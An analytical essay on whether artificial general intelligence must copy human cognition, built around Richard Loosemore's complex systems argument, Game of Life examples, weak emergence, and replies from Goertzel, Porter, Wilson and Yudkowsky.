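# Irreducible complexity in general intelligence, and whether AI must copy human cognition

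## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

Irreducible complexity in general intelligence is the idea that a mind cannot work without certain low-level mechanisms, and that nobody can infer the purpose of these mechanisms from what the mind does. If this is true, can engineers building artificial intelligence (AI) ever find the mechanisms without copying the mind?

Engineers mostly work from purposes to parts. A bridge has to carry lorries across a river, so it needs a deck, and the deck needs something to hold it up. Suppose that human memory relies on constant interference between half-formed thoughts, which looks like a defect, and that thinking fails when the interference stops. Such a process is an opaque mechanism, meaning one that the system needs but whose role makes no sense in terms of what the system as a whole is doing. An engineer who started from what memory is for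 would never include it, while one who copied human memory closely enough would reproduce it without understanding it, along with much that serves no purpose. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks it has been almost impossible to tell which aspects of human thought are necessary for intelligence and which are "kludges" that evolution improvised.

Creationists also use the phrase "irreducible complexity" to argue that some organs could not have evolved because they stop working if they lose any part. That argument plays no role in this debate.

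### General intelligence

The usual definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) compare AI with humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. The researchers propose to test a system on every faculty and see where its scores fall among those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

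Burnell and colleagues draw their list of abilities from human psychology, but they judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. They also think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems. Their focus on abilities is worth keeping, because requiring human-like mechanisms in the definition would presuppose that AI must copy people.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using humans as the standard for general intelligence, because human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The objection has some force, since a faithful copy of human thought would have the same gaps if human thought is a bundle of specialisms. But a rough human standard is enough for asking whether AI must copy human cognition. That standard defines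 general intelligence as the ability to do the range of cognitive work that an educated adult can do, including learning unfamiliar tasks, however the system works internally.

### Complicated and complex systems

A payroll program is complicated in the sense that it may run to a million lines, and perhaps no single person understands all of it. But programmers built its behaviour piece by piece, and someone with enough patience could trace each feature of the output to the lines responsible. In *Thoughts on emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1990) uses programs in COBOL, an old business language, as his example of a system where "you only get out what you put in".

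A complex system, in the technical sense, has many interacting parts and shows overall regularities that nobody can derive analytically, that is, by mathematical reasoning from the rules of the parts without running the system. Size has little to do with it. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who argues from complexity that AI should stay close to human cognition, capitalises "Complex" to distinguish this sense from the ordinary one. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006), which collects posts to a mailing list on advanced AI, describes what people see when they connect many simple, adaptive units. Usually the result is chaos, and sometimes the system locks into one state. A minority, the complex systems, settle into ordered patterns that do not seem to follow from the rules of the units.

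### The Game of Life

Loosemore's example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. The board is an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all the cells change together, by rules that Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, sets out:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
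- A live cell with four or more live neighbours dies, and so does one with fewer than two.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

Most small patterns soon vanish, freeze or repeat in place, but the glider, a pattern of five cells, moves across the grid. In the diagram, a hash is a live cell and a dot is a dead one.

```
     start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
     A B C D   A B C D   A B C D   A B C D   A B C D
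1    . # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
2    . . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
3    # # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
4    . . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At step 1, cells B1 and A3 have one live neighbour each and die, while A2 and B4 have three each and come alive. At step 2, A2 dies with one live neighbour and B3 with four, and A3 and C4 come alive. The pattern is now the original reflected across a diagonal and shifted one cell down. At step 3, C2 and A3 die with one live neighbour each, and B2 and D3 come alive. At step 4, B2 dies with one live neighbour and C3 with four, and C2 and D4 come alive. The pattern now has its original shape, one cell lower and one cell to the right.

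Strictly speaking, nothing has moved, because the cells stay where they are. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its neighbours are live. The rules contain no term for a glider, motion, direction, or any object larger than a cell. After eight steps the glider shares no live cells with the starting pattern, but people still call it the same glider.

The number three in the last rule is a small example of an opaque mechanism. Gliders depend on it. If dead cells came alive with exactly two live neighbours instead, the five starting cells would become eight at the first step, and nothing would glide. But someone who knew only that gliders glide, and wanted to build a world with gliders in it, would have no reason to choose three.

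That person could try rules and watch what happens. Gardner reports that Conway did something like this, choosing his rules after a long period of experimentation in search of interesting and unpredictable behaviour. Trial works well when there are few candidates. A rule of this kind fixes what happens to a live cell and to a dead cell for every count of live neighbours from zero to eight. That makes eighteen yes-or-no choices and 2^18 = 262,144 possible rules, which a computer could run in full. If the outcome may also depend on which neighbours are live, the number of rules rises to 2^512, more than 10^154, and nobody could run more than a tiny fraction of them.

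Conway knew the rules but could not foresee what they would produce. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, was still producing gliders and debris after 460 steps when Gardner first wrote about it. Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan at Case Western Reserve University later ran it until it settled, after 1,103 steps, leaving six gliders moving outward and a scatter of static or blinking remains. Conway also conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and offered $50 to the first person to prove or disprove it. The conjecture is false, because a "glider gun" emits a new glider at regular intervals forever.

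Glider guns, together with patterns that destroy gliders on contact, can also act as logic gates, and Conway proved that such gates can make up a universal computer inside the game. The philosopher Mark Bedau concludes in *Weak Emergence* (1997) that no procedure can decide, for every Life pattern, whether it will ever settle down, because no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will ever halt.

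### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers call patterns like the glider emergent, a word they use in two senses. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a large-scale phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the rules of the parts, even if someone could in principle compute it from them. It is strongly emergent when nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle. Everything in Life is at most weakly emergent, since the rules and the starting pattern fix every later state. Chalmers accepts consciousness as the one clear case of strong emergence. Bedau finds the strong kind "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no thriving research programme that relies on it.

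"Unexpected" depends on who is looking, and Bedau's definition of weak emergence removes that dependence. A large-scale property is weakly emergent, for Bedau, if one can derive it from the small-scale rules and the outside conditions (such as the starting state), but only by simulation, which means working through the steps one after another. A calculator of unlimited speed would have to do the same. (Stephen Wolfram's term for a process that allows no quicker route is computational irreducibility.)

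By this stricter test, a lone glider hardly counts as emergent. Working through four steps shows that its shape repeats, so anyone can then calculate its later positions without simulating them. After a million steps, it will be 250,000 cells down and 250,000 to the right of where it started. Bedau knows of no such shortcut for the R pentomino. Behaviour that has to be simulated can still follow statistical laws. For example, random starting patterns usually produce a glider quickly, and an observer can measure how often by watching many runs. This very simple world therefore contains some behaviour with an exact shortcut, some with a statistical one, and some with no known shortcut. An engineer who knows only that a mind is a complex system cannot yet say which of these to expect.

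The dispute about AI concerns weak emergence. General intelligence is defined by what a system can do, and none of the arguments about copying it depends on anything in the brain being impossible to deduce in principle. The worry is practical, because the facts about neurons may determine everything about how people think and still give an engineer no usable way to work out the thinking from those facts. Chalmers's 1990 notes define emergence in a way that fits this worry rather well, as what happens when a designed system turns out to have interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. Someone building AI already has general intelligence as a goal but doesn't have a design that produces it.

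### Levels of description, and what it means to emulate

Suppose a woman half-recognises a friend across the street. An observer could describe this at four levels and try to copy her at any of them.

| Level | The episode at this level | What a copy has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Neurons fire and pass chemical signals to one another | The cells, their connections and their activity |
| Subconceptual processes | Many small features, such as a gait or a hairline, strengthen or weaken a match | Graded quantities and their effects on each other |
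| Concepts | "That looks like Anna, but Anna lives in Lisbon" | How memory, attention and reasoning lead from thought to thought |
| Behaviour | She hesitates, then waves | What she does |

The subconceptual level is the least familiar. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued for it on the basis of connectionist models, which are networks of simple units that compute with numbers in parallel. The numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use, but more abstract than neurons. In *Connectionist Reduction of Rule Interpretation*, Smolensky shows how the levels relate by imagining a brain, a connectionist computer and an ordinary computer with a symbolic program, all carrying out the same piece of thinking. Smolensky holds that a complete and precise account of cognition lies at the subconceptual level, and that descriptions in terms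 of whole concepts approximate it. If this is right, an engineer who copies thinking only as a sequence of concepts copies an approximation of cognition.

"Higher level" in this debate means further above the neurons. A higher-level copy of human thinking is not a better-than-human one.

The word "copy" needs care too. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside. An emulation gives the same outputs because it has the same internal causal workings, down to a chosen level of detail. Their illustration is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out,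 and it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer would either find the memory or report that there was none. (Bedau's "simulation", which works through every step of the real rules, is closer to what they call emulation.)

Zanichelli and colleagues have biological detail in mind, but the test also applies at other levels. At the level of cells, emulation means whole brain emulation, the reproduction of a particular brain in software from a scan. Cognitive-level emulation would reproduce how human thinking works in terms of concepts, memory, attention and reasoning, without reproducing the cells. At the level of behaviour alone, there are no inner workings to match, so only simulation is possible.

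A simulation can safely leave out a system's lower levels only if the system has scale separation, meaning that some level can be simulated accurately without simulating the levels below it. In the Game of Life, one can predict a glider's path without tracking individual cells until it hits something, at which point the outcome depends on exactly which cells are live. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a level, or where it would be. Zanichelli and colleagues, who work on cell-by-cell emulation, consider it a central unresolved question which biological details matter. The candidates include particular proteins, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust neurons' activity.

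### Four answers and four questions of fact

Researchers give four main answers to the engineer's question. Loosemore argues that designers working from purposes will probably miss what intelligence needs, so they should stay close to the human mind at the cognitive level. Others hold that known principles of reasoning and decision, especially probability theory, are enough to design an intelligence without regard to the particular features of the human mind. Many expect search and training to find whatever hidden mechanisms are necessary, whether or not anyone ever understands them. A fourth group holds that copying the mind at a level above the neurons cannot work. Some of them believe thinking cannot be separated from the cells that carry it out, while Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can model a complex system like the brain mathematically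 in a form that a computer could run.

The right answer depends largely on four factual questions. Can anyone predict a complex system's large-scale behaviour from the rules of its parts, accurately enough to guide design? Do brains and working intelligent machines depend on parts whose role nobody can explain? How much of human thinking have researchers reproduced above the level of neurons, and how well do the results perform? And how capable are the AI systems whose builders did not try to copy human thinking?

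## The case for staying close to human cognition

Loosemore advised staying close to the human mind because he worried that, if intelligence is a complex system, the usual way of designing AI will fail, and the failures will look like ordinary difficulties that more work could overcome. He called this the complex systems problem. He first described it on a mailing list in 2005 and reworked it until 2013, often while quarrelling with other people who hoped to build AGI. Some of his statements were too strong, but the version that can be defended is an argument about risk.

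### Local rules that resemble the goal

*The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to base AI design on Bayesian inference, the method in probability theory for revising beliefs as evidence comes in. Loosemore argued that designers choose a system's parts by thinking about what the finished system should do. For example, someone who wants a machine that weighs evidence well builds it from small units that each weigh evidence well. Loosemore saw no justification for this step, because the builder cannot know that the whole will behave like the units until the complete system has developed in a real environment.

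He expected such a machine to work well for a while on a few well-organised pieces of knowledge and then gradually fail. He compared this to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface. The first tiles fit because each small patch looks flat, but the pattern goes wrong as it spreads. He also compared the designers to Ptolemaic astronomers, who matched the planets' paths by adding circles to circles. With enough circles they could have matched any path, but the real mechanism had nothing to do with circles.

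The next day Loosemore (2005) turned this into an argument from experience. He imagined a complexity researcher who has studied vast numbers of adaptive systems and found that their overall behaviour tends to differ greatly from their local mechanisms. To this researcher, an AI that was Bayesian both in its parts and as a whole would be a "freak". Loosemore granted that the core rules of inference might be perfectly predictable. He saw the problem in the machinery for learning and for grounding (connecting internal symbols to things in the world through the senses and action). He said these are the most adaptive parts of the system, and that adaptive parts tend to make a system chaotic, dead or complex.

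The sample behind this induction is skewed. Researchers call a system complex because its overall behaviour surprised them, so the systems on their list will naturally show little resemblance between parts and whole. Loosemore's experience does support the narrower conclusion that a resemblance between a unit's rule and the desired behaviour is no evidence that the units will produce that behaviour. In the Game of Life, for example, gliders emerge from rules that look nothing like gliding.

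In the 2005 post, Loosemore observed that systems with vastly different local rules often show the same overall patterns. If intelligence were one of those patterns, a builder could produce it from rules quite unlike those in a human mind, so his observation counts against the advice to copy people.

In a later exchange with James Ratcliff, another subscriber to an AGI mailing list, Loosemore gave an example of how a seemingly harmless design choice could make a project fail. He imagined a system that stores the statement "I like cats" with a number, 0.9, for how true it is. Suppose this method works on a small scale but fails as the system grows, and the only designs that scale up store no such number. Their symbols carry other quantities, which have no interpretation, and a truth value appears only when some operation runs over a cluster of connected symbols. An engineer could adjust the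 numbers in the original design for years without arriving at the design that works, because the fault lies in storing truth values at all.

Ratcliff thought the two designs were more alike than this suggests, because a practical system would probably calculate the 0.9 from other facts, such as a fondness for a cat called Rosemary, and both designs would have to revise the result after an encounter with a disliked cat. Loosemore had offered the example in reply to Goertzel's earlier argument that a well-built system could tune its own parameters. Loosemore thought no amount of tuning would lead the first design to replace its own architecture. But Goertzel had also pointed out that Loosemore's case rested on intuition too, and the example does not change that. It illustrates what the complex systems problem would look like but does not show whether any real design has it.

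### The 2007 paper and a blogger's objection

When a critic on an internet forum accused him of offering no argument, Loosemore pointed to *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007) and *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (2013). The 2007 paper introduced the term "global-local disconnect" for the missing analytic link between the rules of a system's parts and the behaviour of the whole. He reasoned that because complex systems often show this disconnect, and intelligence arguably involves at least some complexity, nobody should expect to work out an AI's behaviour analytically from its mechanisms. In his view, engineers who try to derive mechanisms from a list of desired abilities are attempting the same impossible derivation in reverse. He concluded that AI should become an experimental science.

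He did not think anyone could prove the premise about intelligence, because a proof would have to connect the mechanisms of a mind to its overall behaviour, and the disconnect is the absence of such a connection. He relied instead on signs, including that nobody had found an analytic account of how the mind behaves. That is weak evidence, since in 2007 nobody had a complete account of the mind, analytic or otherwise.

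A blogger who reviewed the paper in March 2008 accepted its premise but rejected its conclusion. The blogger argued that a planning program has to search through a great many possible plans because usually no formula can pick out the best one without a search. If such a formula existed, the program would be unnecessary. Even a strictly logical planner therefore has a gap between its rules and its results. Since the logical approach itself produces this kind of complexity, in the blogger's view it is hardly a reason to abandon that approach. The blogger conceded that hard problems call for approximations, which seldom follow from the statement of the problem, and that experiment may then have to replace proof. A reader of the blog said more bluntly that programmers have known since Alan Turing that they cannot predict in general what a program will do, but still write programs that work.

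Loosemore replied that the blogger had mistaken his argument, which rested on what the mechanisms of all the systems that people call complex have in common, not on the difficulty of high-level tasks like planning. He summed up this common property as "tangled and nonlinear", meaning that the parts depend on one another in ways that nobody can write down as clean, solvable equations. He said that every proposal for AGI contains such mechanisms somewhere, especially once it explains how the system develops. He admitted that the common property was very hard to define and that no fixed set of features always produces complexity.

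This also partly answers the reader's point about working programs. Programmers succeed largely because they keep the parts of a program separate, so they can test whether each part does its job. Nobody could state what job an opaque mechanism does, so programmers can test it only by how well the whole system performs.

### The four features

In April 2008, on his website, Loosemore was bolder about definitions. He listed four features of parts that he considered enough to defeat understanding:

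- Memory: a part uses stored information about the past in deciding what to do now.
- Development: a part changes its character over time, for instance by adapting.
- Identity: the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, as well as on their types.
- Nonlinearity: the functions that describe the parts' behaviour are far from simple proportion.

A mind that learns could hardly do without any of them. The woman who half-recognises her friend Anna across the street is comparing a face with faces she has seen before. If she finds out that Anna has moved back from Lisbon, she will recognise her more readily tomorrow. Her concept of Anna has connections that her concept of another friend lacks, and a slight turn of Anna's head can make her certain.

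The features are not necessary for complexity. A cell in the Game of Life has no record of anything before the present step, never changes its rule and is interchangeable with every other cell, so Life has only one of the four features, nonlinearity. The definition in *Complex Systems* (2015), a short manifesto for the field, requires many interrelated parts, the absence of central control, and emergent behaviour. It lists explicit nonlinear relationships, explicit memory and adaptation among the "optional extras", and does not mention identity. Loosemore argued that the four features lead to complexity, not that complexity requires them. He challenged readers to find any natural or engineered system that has all four and that anyone understands, and he added that no engineer had ever tried to make such a system produce an overall behaviour chosen in advance.

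Ed Porter, writing on the AGI mailing list, answered the challenge by citing Soar and LIDA, two cognitive architectures, which are general-purpose programs that combine perception, memory, learning and action. He thought that both probably had all four features and worked more or less as planned. His strongest example was Google's computing system, which stored vast amounts of information, kept adapting its indexes, distinguished individual users, made many nonlinear decisions, and had run stably for about a decade.

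Loosemore replied that he had never denied that narrow AI could work, only that anyone could extend such systems into AGI. He said builders had hidden the effects of complexity by "mollycoddling" their systems, which meant running them for short periods, keeping them in restricted environments and not making them ground their own symbols. If a system ran on its own for a lifetime in a general environment, he argued, those effects would dominate.

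Porter had the better argument here, because the original claim covered every system with the four features, while the amended one covers only large, general, long-running systems. As Porter complained, Loosemore gave no way of estimating how large a system must be, or how much of each feature it must have, before design becomes impossible. But Porter's counterexamples are limited. If a search engine works roughly as its designers hoped after years of adjustment, nobody derived its behaviour from its parts, and Porter allowed for "a little experimentation" in the systems he had in mind. He also agreed that getting all the parts of a human-level AI to work together automatically could be very hard, but he disputed that Loosemore had shown the problem to be insoluble by ordinary means.

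### The concept-builder example

Because people kept misreading the argument, Loosemore illustrated it in 2008 with an invented mind. In this example, evolution hits upon "concept-builder" units while improving simple nervous systems. The units form a system that Loosemore called "organized mayhem". Each unit competes constantly with the others and spends much of its energy doing so, though most are inactive at any given moment. Occasionally a unit creates new units, or picks out a small cluster of others and follows what they do.

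People can observe this system to a limited extent by introspection, and what they find seems orderly. One unit appears to represent "chair", another "upside-down", another "desperation". When units spawn, two existing concepts seem to combine into a new one. An engineer who noticed enough of these regularities would take the system for a sensible design with some noise and waste left over from evolution, and would build a tidier version. In that version, the meaning of each unit and the procedure for forming new concepts would be precisely defined.

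The tidy version fails because the original's intelligence came from competition among its mechanisms and would collapse if some of them were missing. Loosemore compared the original to an ecology whose species stay in balance without cooperating.

The disorder need not be large. Perhaps 99% of the system makes sense and only 1% seems to serve no purpose. Loosemore thought it hopeless to build the sensible 99% and then try to add what was missing, because what the missing mechanisms must do for the system would have no relationship to what they look like. An empty bolt hole shows what size of bolt to look for, but in the concept-builder system the engineer would have to search through every possible mechanism, any of which might be the right one. Perhaps nothing added to the tidy version could make it work, because every design that works as well as a human mind might have some such oddity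 throughout.

The story shows that the complex systems problem is coherent. It gives no reason to believe that minds are like this, and the figures of 99% and 1% are not estimates. It also assumes more than complex systems in general support. In Life, the number of neighbours needed to bring a dead cell to life partly predicts how patterns behave. If two are enough, patterns tend to grow explosively, and if it takes at least four, no pattern can spread beyond the rectangle that encloses it. Somebody looking for gliders can use such facts to rule out many rules without running them. If the missing 1% of a mind gave even that much guidance, the search would be long but not hopeless.

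### Three options and an argument from risk

Loosemore saw three ways for a builder to proceed. The middle column below gives his assessment of each, assuming that intelligence needs opaque mechanisms. The last column adds the case in which intelligence does not need them.

| What the builder does | If intelligence needs opaque mechanisms | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a tidy design and hopes that it works | It never works | It can work |
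| Builds a tidy design, then searches for whatever is missing | It could work in principle, but the search might take as long as evolution did | It can work, with little or no search |
| Stays as close as possible to the human cognitive system | It could work, if the copy is close enough for small adjustments to do the rest | It can work, but the builder has copied much that serves no purpose |

He thought many AI researchers were relying on a tidy design. He placed Goertzel among the "more enlightened" ones, who expected to search for a design. He preferred to stay close to human cognition because evolution had already done that search.

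The Game of Life illustrates how much it helps to start close to a working design. A builder who knows only that they want gliders faces 262,144 possible rules, each with eighteen yes-or-no entries. A builder who has copied Conway's rule with three entries wrong, but doesn't know which three, has only 816 possible corrections to try. Without correction, though, the near-copy will probably not work. A glider's motion depends on ten of the eighteen entries, so one random mistake leaves it intact eight times in eighteen, and three random mistakes leave it intact only about 7% of the time. The corrections are also easy to list only because the copier already knows that the rule consists of these eighteen entries. A copier who didn't know that dead cells can come alive would leave out the entries that control this, and so could not correct them.

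John Rose, another subscriber, made the related objection that a monkey's brain is already close to a human one, and he doubted that a simulation could get closer. He also suspected that evolution on Earth had never reached some other workable designs that depend on complexity in their own ways. Loosemore's advice needs a measure of closeness that counts people's designs as near enough but excludes monkeys, and he didn't offer one.

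Loosemore insisted that he was arguing about risks, not certainties. He asked how likely it was that intelligent systems are complex, and what would happen if they were and builders had ignored the possibility. He thought the danger so great that builders should assume these systems are complex. Two years earlier, he had conceded in a postscript to his posts that a complete Bayesian AGI might escape the problem, which he said would be "extraordinarily interesting".

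Staying close to human cognition is a precaution, and whether it is worth taking depends on how much work and delay it requires. An engineer who takes it must know in detail how human cognition works. If psychology cannot supply that knowledge for fifty years, the engineer must wait fifty years, possibly to avoid a danger that never existed. Loosemore wrote much about the danger but little about what avoiding it would require. His reasoning works better as advice to a whole field, which can assign some of its people to the human-like approach, than as advice that everyone should adopt.

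He also said that builders could never find out exactly how large the risk was. If the problem were real, they would see no clear sign of it. They would make progress in particular areas, fail to combine the pieces, and conclude that they needed to do more work. In the same discussions, he claimed that the previous fifty years of AI had gone exactly as the complex systems problem predicts.

That history does little to support his view. We would expect projects to begin well and then stall if intelligence depends on opaque mechanisms, but also if it is merely very difficult to engineer, or if computers were still far too slow. The pattern is about as probable under each explanation, so it gives us little reason to favour one over the others.

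Failed attempts to build general AI cannot refute the thesis, but a successful one could. In 2005 Loosemore challenged his opponents to demonstrate a working system that creates new and increasingly abstract concepts, in areas far from its original programming, by interacting with a rich environment. The system had to contain no code that would make it liable to become complex. A general AI that learned through thoroughly tangled parts would fail that condition, so it would not refute his claim about the nature of intelligence. It would still refute his claim that searching for the right mechanisms takes impossibly long, which is the main reason for preferring a human-like design. The record of AI since 2008 therefore bears directly on his advice.

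### Theoretical psychology

In October 2005 Loosemore proposed a software development environment for building many cognitive systems quickly and varying their local mechanisms. This was how he meant to stay close to human cognition, rather than by writing down a theory of the mind and programming it. He wanted someone who was not an expert programmer to be able, within a week, to produce 100 different designs, feed them all the same data about an environment, analyse what happened inside them and compare their behaviour side by side. The researcher could then start on another 100 the next week. He also wanted to give small systems different motivations and let them interact in simple virtual worlds, to see which would stay stable and cooperate under threat.

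Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, denied that any of this was new. He wrote that people had been tinkering for at least two decades with systems made from a "stew of local dynamics", such as John Holland's classifier systems and Boicho Kokinov's DUAL and AMBR. He thought the proposed tools were too general to contribute anything to the real problem, which was to find the right mechanisms. He found the work on motivation less unreasonable but extremely unsafe. He thought that designing an AI's motives by trial and error would probably get everyone killed, and that human-like systems were a bad place to start.

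In another message that day, Wilson (2005) challenged the figure of 100 designs a week. He argued that people can invent and specify only so much detail in a week, so the designs must either have very simple specifications, which makes the search coarse, or be very similar to one another, which means the search moves slowly through an enormous space. The plan might work if intelligence came in modules and the researcher only had to find the right way to connect them, but then most of the labour would go into making the modules. Wilson cited as a precedent Eurisko, a self-modifying program for which Douglas Lenat tried hundreds of hand-written rules of thumb while the program explored its own variations.

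The arithmetic supports Wilson. At 100 a week, it would take fifty years to go through the 262,144 rules of the Life type. Those rules are defined by only eighteen yes-or-no features, and a mind surely has more. The plan is feasible only if something narrows the field first. Going through the 816 corrections to a near-copy of Conway's rule, for example, would take about eight weeks. So the side-by-side comparisons and the advice to stay close to human cognition depend on each other, though Loosemore usually argued for them separately.

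The 2007 paper called this kind of research "theoretical psychology", which meant using systematic experiments to discover how proposed local mechanisms relate to overall performance. By 2013 Loosemore had extended the idea from AI to the study of people. The *Manifesto* treats human cognition as at least partly complex, which Loosemore considered almost certain, and argues that the normal habits of cognitive science will therefore never lead to a unified theory of it. Psychologists look for the best model of each ability separately. For example, the best model of reading might require a word's activation to fade within a fraction of a second, while the best model of memory for lists might require it to last for several seconds. Each model would fit its own experiments, but they could not both describe the same mind. Two slightly worse models might be compatible, but psychologists would not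 look for them because they want the best model of each ability.

As a remedy, he proposed replacing single models with generators, each of which produces many models as its parameters vary. A framework, a rough draft of a complete theory of cognition, would organise the generators. Researchers would then use constraint relaxation, in which the requirements of the different models adjust to one another until a compatible set emerges. The *Manifesto* describes one such framework, a generalised form of connectionism. It says the method will require a new class of software tools, and the central tool of the 2005 proposal had still not been built eight years later.

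Loosemore claimed that on the few occasions when researchers had tried something similar, impressive results came quickly. The best candidate for such an occasion is the connectionism of the 1980s, on which his framework builds. In 1981 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of how people perceive letters. It has units for the strokes of letters, for whole letters and for words, and each active unit strengthens the units it is consistent with and weakens their rivals. The model reproduces the finding that people identify a letter more easily within a word. It also reproduces the advantage for letters in pronounceable nonsense such as "mave", although it contains no rules of pronunciation. This happens because the nonsense string partly activates the units for many real words, which then strengthen the units for its letters. The model's behaviour therefore follows a pattern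 that is not written into the rules for its units, as Loosemore would expect.

It is a good example, but it covers only letter perception. The connectionists also gave AI backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing their errors backwards through the layers. People who prefer training to copying human cognition can claim that success as evidence for their view.

The premise has since gained ground in cognitive science. In *Reframing Cognitive Science as a Complexity Science*, Favela and Amon (2023) argue that concepts such as emergence, nonlinearity and self-organisation, used quantitatively, can explain cognitive systems with mathematical rigour. Their work only partly supports Loosemore's argument, because he inferred from complexity that analysis fails and experiment must replace it, whereas they see complexity science as a source of better analysis.

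### Psychological data instead of brain scans

To copy the human mind, Loosemore looked to psychology rather than the brain. In 2010 he and the psychologist Trevor Harley published a chapter on how useful localisation data, which show where in the brain something happens, are to cognitive psychology. Other psychologists had been asking the same question. In *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, Page points out that every serious theory of cognition already accepts that thinking takes place somewhere in the brain, so it is gratifying but unsurprising when different tasks produce different patterns of activity. Many theories make no necessary prediction about those patterns, so researchers cannot use a scan to decide between them.

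The difficulty is acute for anyone copying a mind at the cognitive level. For example, in one model of word recognition, candidate words suppress each other until only one is left, while in another, evidence for each word accumulates independently. Both processes could occur in the same patch of brain tissue, so a scan showing activity there would be consistent with either model. Reaction times might distinguish them, because suppression should slow people down when a word resembles many others.

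The objection applies more to some uses of brain data than to others. *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* separates research that tries to locate parts of the cognitive system from research that tests theories. Researchers trying to locate the parts must take their definitions of them from psychology, so their results cannot correct those definitions. But researchers can use brain scans to test a theory of cognition once they add explicit proposals about how the theory relates to the brain. A builder following Loosemore's advice would have no reason to reject such evidence. The preference for psychology is sound as a starting point, because the generators produce predictions about behaviour, but treating it as a rule would be a handicap.

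### Whether a higher-level copy would include the hidden mechanisms

Loosemore's advice seems to undermine itself. He warns that thinking, as people observe it, gives a tidy picture that leaves out the crucial part, yet he recommends copying the mind at the level of thinking. In December 2007 an AI developer who had read him came to the obvious conclusion that one should ignore the brain's low-level design, observe its high-level patterns, and reproduce them on top of a low-level design that is easier to understand. In the concept-builder story, the engineer does this and ends up with the tidy version that fails.

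Loosemore located the hidden mechanisms in concept-like units, not in neurons. The units that compete in his invented mind represent concepts such as "chair" and "desperation". In his reply to the 2008 blogger, he described basic units that stand for objects and actions and interact in ways that make rough sense, together with a few "funky" mechanisms that hold the system together but mean nothing at the high level. In the cat example, the quantities without an interpretation belong to the symbols. A copy could therefore leave out the neurons and still include these mechanisms, provided it reproduces how the concept-like units actually affect one another, and not merely the sequence of thoughts that people report from introspection. The proper target is closer to Smolensky's subconceptual level than to a description in terms of whole concepts.

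Researchers who copy human cognition must still find mechanisms that nobody could deduce. Psychological experiments can help because they record messy details that introspection leaves out. For example, when someone means to say "cat" but says "rat", the error resembles the intended word in both meaning and sound, which suggests that words compete on both at once. Researchers could automatically generate thousands of models with different kinds of competition and keep those that match people's errors and speed, even if nobody understood why they worked. Staying close to human cognition then becomes a kind of search, which differs from Goertzel's approach mainly in that it starts near a design that works and has human data to guide it.

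The data may not guide the design precisely enough. Two models can make the same errors in the laboratory but differ in a mechanism that matters only over years of learning, which is where Loosemore expected complexity to cause problems. He also assumed that the hidden mechanisms lie at the level of concept-like units. The general argument about complex systems gives no reason to place them there rather than in the timing of neurons or the chemicals that adjust their activity. If even one indispensable mechanism lies at that lower level, a copy of the concept-like units will fail in the same way as the tidy design, and its behaviour will not reveal what is missing.

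## The case for designing intelligence from known principles

Keeping an AI's design close to the human mind is a precaution for builders who don't understand how the mind works. An engineer who knew what jobs a mind has to do, and what counts as doing them well, could find other mechanisms for those jobs instead of copying the ones that evolved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose plans Loosemore attacked in 2005, thought mathematics already provided much of this knowledge.

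### Bayes as a measure of success

In the exchange with Loosemore that September, Yudkowsky denied that he thought intelligence was only Bayesian inference. He used Bayesian inference and expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) to measure how powerful an intelligence is. He compared this to measuring aerodynamic lift, which is not enough to build an aeroplane, though someone who cannot do it will probably never build one.

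To justify applying one measure to every kind of mind, Yudkowsky appealed to proofs that a reasoner must follow the standard rules of probability to be consistent. A well-known argument of this kind uses bets. Suppose a machine will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. If it buys both, it spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather, because its two probabilities add up to more than one. The argument does not depend on neurons or on how the machine arrived at its odds.

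Yudkowsky also challenged Loosemore to name three subtleties of real intelligence that this theory leaves out. He bet that he could describe how AIXI, given infinite computing power, would handle each one. AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It treats its experience as the output of an unknown computer program and considers every program that fits what it has observed. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its prediction method comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, and no real computer can carry it out.

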